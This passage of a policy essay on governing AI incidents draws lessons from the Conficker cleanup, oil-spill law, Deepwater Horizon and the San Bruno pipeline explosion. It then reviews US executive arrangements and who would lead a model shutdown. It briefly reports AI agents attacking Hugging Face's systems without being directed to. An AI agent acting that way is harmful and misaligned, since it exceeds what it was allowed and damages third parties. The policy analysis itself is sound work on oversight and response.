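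The group did worst at cleaning infected computers. It could not make owners or internet providers act, and at least five million machines were still infected when the members gave their interviews. Some members called the cleanup an "absolute failure". Others doubted that anyone could have succeeded, so a government leader might have failed too. Nobody identified the malware's author either, but members reasonably considered that a job for the police.

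One member described the US government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". That is probably too harsh, since Piscitello lists the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Defense among those that monitored the worm and cooperated to contain it. But most members who discussed the subject said they gave the government information and received none back. They disagreed about whether they wanted the government to do more.

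None of the group's members had made the worm, so they could share evidence without incriminating themselves. Responders to an AI incident may lack this advantage, because a developer whose own model caused the harm would have the most useful evidence and also the most to lose by sharing it. Even after reviewing a fairly successful voluntary effort, Piscitello concluded that future responses might need both volunteers and formal arrangements.

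### Oil spills and the federal coordinator

American oil-spill law combines company duties with a public lead responder. Congress strengthened it in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. Owners of tankers and many oil facilities must prepare a response plan, arrange enough equipment and crews to handle a worst-case spill as far as practicable, and hold drills. They must name someone with full authority to start the response, and whoever is in charge of the ship or facility must report a spill immediately. The polluter does much of the clean-up and pays for most of it.

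But a federal official oversees the polluter's response. The government designates this on-scene coordinator for each part of the country before any spill occurs. If a spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, federal officials must direct everyone's efforts, including those of state agencies and private companies. A polluter that disobeys an order without good cause can face daily fines or a penalty of up to three times what the government spends from its clean-up fund. The coordinator also decides, in consultation with the state's governor, when the clean-up is complete.

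This arrangement covers most of the tasks that a shutdown duty doesn't cover. It also works when nobody knows who spilled the oil, because the coordinator can hire contractors with money from the fund while looking for the polluter. In July 2026, Hugging Face had to stop the attack on its systems by itself, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows that a public lead responder can lack the means to stop an accident itself. In April 2010 an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's damaged well for 87 days. The Coast Guard led the response but had no equipment for plugging a well about a mile under water, so it depended on BP and its contractors, who had not prepared a quick way to do it either.

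The government also struggled to find out how serious the leak was. Officials first estimated 1,000 barrels a day, then 5,000, but government scientists later put the flow at more than 50,000. BP eventually pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its statements about the flow. An official leading the response to an AI incident could face the same problem, since the developer would know the most about its model and might have reasons to play down the danger.

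Even so, a public leader made a difference by doing things BP could not have done on its own authority. The government brought in its own scientists to question BP's plans, and it coordinated thousands of boats and the closure of fishing grounds.

An AI incident would be harder for such a coordinator to manage than an oil spill. Oil moves slowly enough to track and can be in only one place at a time, whereas a model can run in several countries at once, and an agent may finish its work before the coordinator gets involved. AI companies would therefore need permission to take urgent steps before the coordinator arrived, as oil companies' response plans already allow.

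### The gas that burned for 95 minutes

The San Bruno pipeline explosion is the best support for a capability duty. On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) burst under a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. Firefighters arrived within minutes and had clear authority over the scene, but they could not put out the fire while the pipeline kept feeding it.

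PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas. Its nearest valves had no remote controls, so workers had to drive to them and close them by hand. The National Transportation Safety Board found that automatic or remotely controlled valves would have greatly reduced the delay.

The investigators also found that the company had no detailed procedure for an emergency of this size and had not put one person clearly in charge. Its control room staff struggled to pinpoint the burst. Better valves would have helped, but someone would still have needed to know which ones to close and have the authority to close them.

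In April 2022, more than eleven years after the explosion, the federal pipeline regulator published a rule covering many new and replaced pipelines at least six inches wide. Operators must install valves that can quickly isolate a burst section and close them as soon as practicable, no later than 30 minutes after identifying the rupture. They must also contact the local emergency services immediately.

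The rule has two weaknesses that would matter for AI. Operators must have procedures for identifying ruptures quickly, but the 30 minutes begin only when the operator identifies the rupture, so one that takes an hour to do so could stop the gas after 90 minutes and still meet the deadline. The rule also does not require operators to add the valves to all existing pipelines. A shutdown law with the same gaps would do little about a developer whose staff misread the first alert, or about a model already in use.

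The 30-minute limit is still much better than the word "promptly" in SB 1047, because a company can practise meeting it and an inspector can check whether it does. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". PG&E could in theory stop the gas on the night of the explosion, but it did so only after a delay.

San Bruno also shows why neither kind of responder can replace the other. The fire service could evacuate the neighbourhood but could not close the valves, which PG&E controlled. PG&E had no authority to clear the streets. A faster valve would have made the fire smaller, which is a very good reason to require one, but firefighters would still have been needed.

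### Who leads now

The US government has not named anyone to do for AI what a fire chief does for fires or a coordinator does for oil spills. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), came closest to assigning responsibilities. It divides the main tasks as follows.

| Official | Task |
|---|---|
| Secretary of War | Defend the department's own computer systems |
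| Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Defend civilian federal systems and help others, such as rural hospitals, obtain security tools |
| Secretary of the Treasury | Set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs |
| Director of the Office of Management and Budget | Look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws |
| Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists |
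| Director of the National Security Agency | Decide which models are "covered frontier models" |
| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

The order also requires the Treasury, War and Homeland Security secretaries to design a voluntary framework with developers, but puts none of the three in charge. They must consult the National Cyber Director and other officials. The framework lets a company give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

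These preparations are mostly sensible, and the order was not meant to be an emergency plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order directs agencies to protect federal systems and work with companies on security. The Treasury's clearinghouse is the nearest thing to a coordinating body, but its role is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If an agent were using one of those flaws to attack a water company, the clearinghouse could help fix the flaw, but the order does not give the Treasury the job of finding the agent's developer or arranging a shutdown.

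The Attorney General's task would not fill the gap. It applies to anyone who "utilizes AI" to gain illegal access to a computer, but nobody directed OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Even when a criminal is responsible, prosecutors normally act after most of the damage is done.

Under a 2016 presidential directive, the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads investigations of major cyber incidents, and Homeland Security leads in helping victims protect their systems. That division could be useful when an AI agent breaks into a network. It fits less well when a model gives hospitals dangerous advice, because there may be no intruder to investigate and no network to repair.

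The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says there is no US federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. It points out that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report incidents, but that "reporting is not response". IFP, a think tank, recommends that the White House set clear roles as part of preparing for AI that automates AI research.

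Without a plan, the decision would probably go to the most senior officials available. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played a committee of the National Security Council and had to recommend how the United States should respond. Such a committee is better suited to deciding whether to shut down part of the internet or warn a foreign government than to calling a cloud company at night to ask whether a particular server has stopped.

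Perez warns that a single authority, once named, would still have to keep a line open to every company able to stop part of a system, put their actions in the right order, and check that each stop had worked. He also recommends that the authority keep a plan that doesn't depend on the AI systems it may order stopped. For example, an agency that used a frontier model to sort its incident reports would need another way to sort them after that model was shut down.
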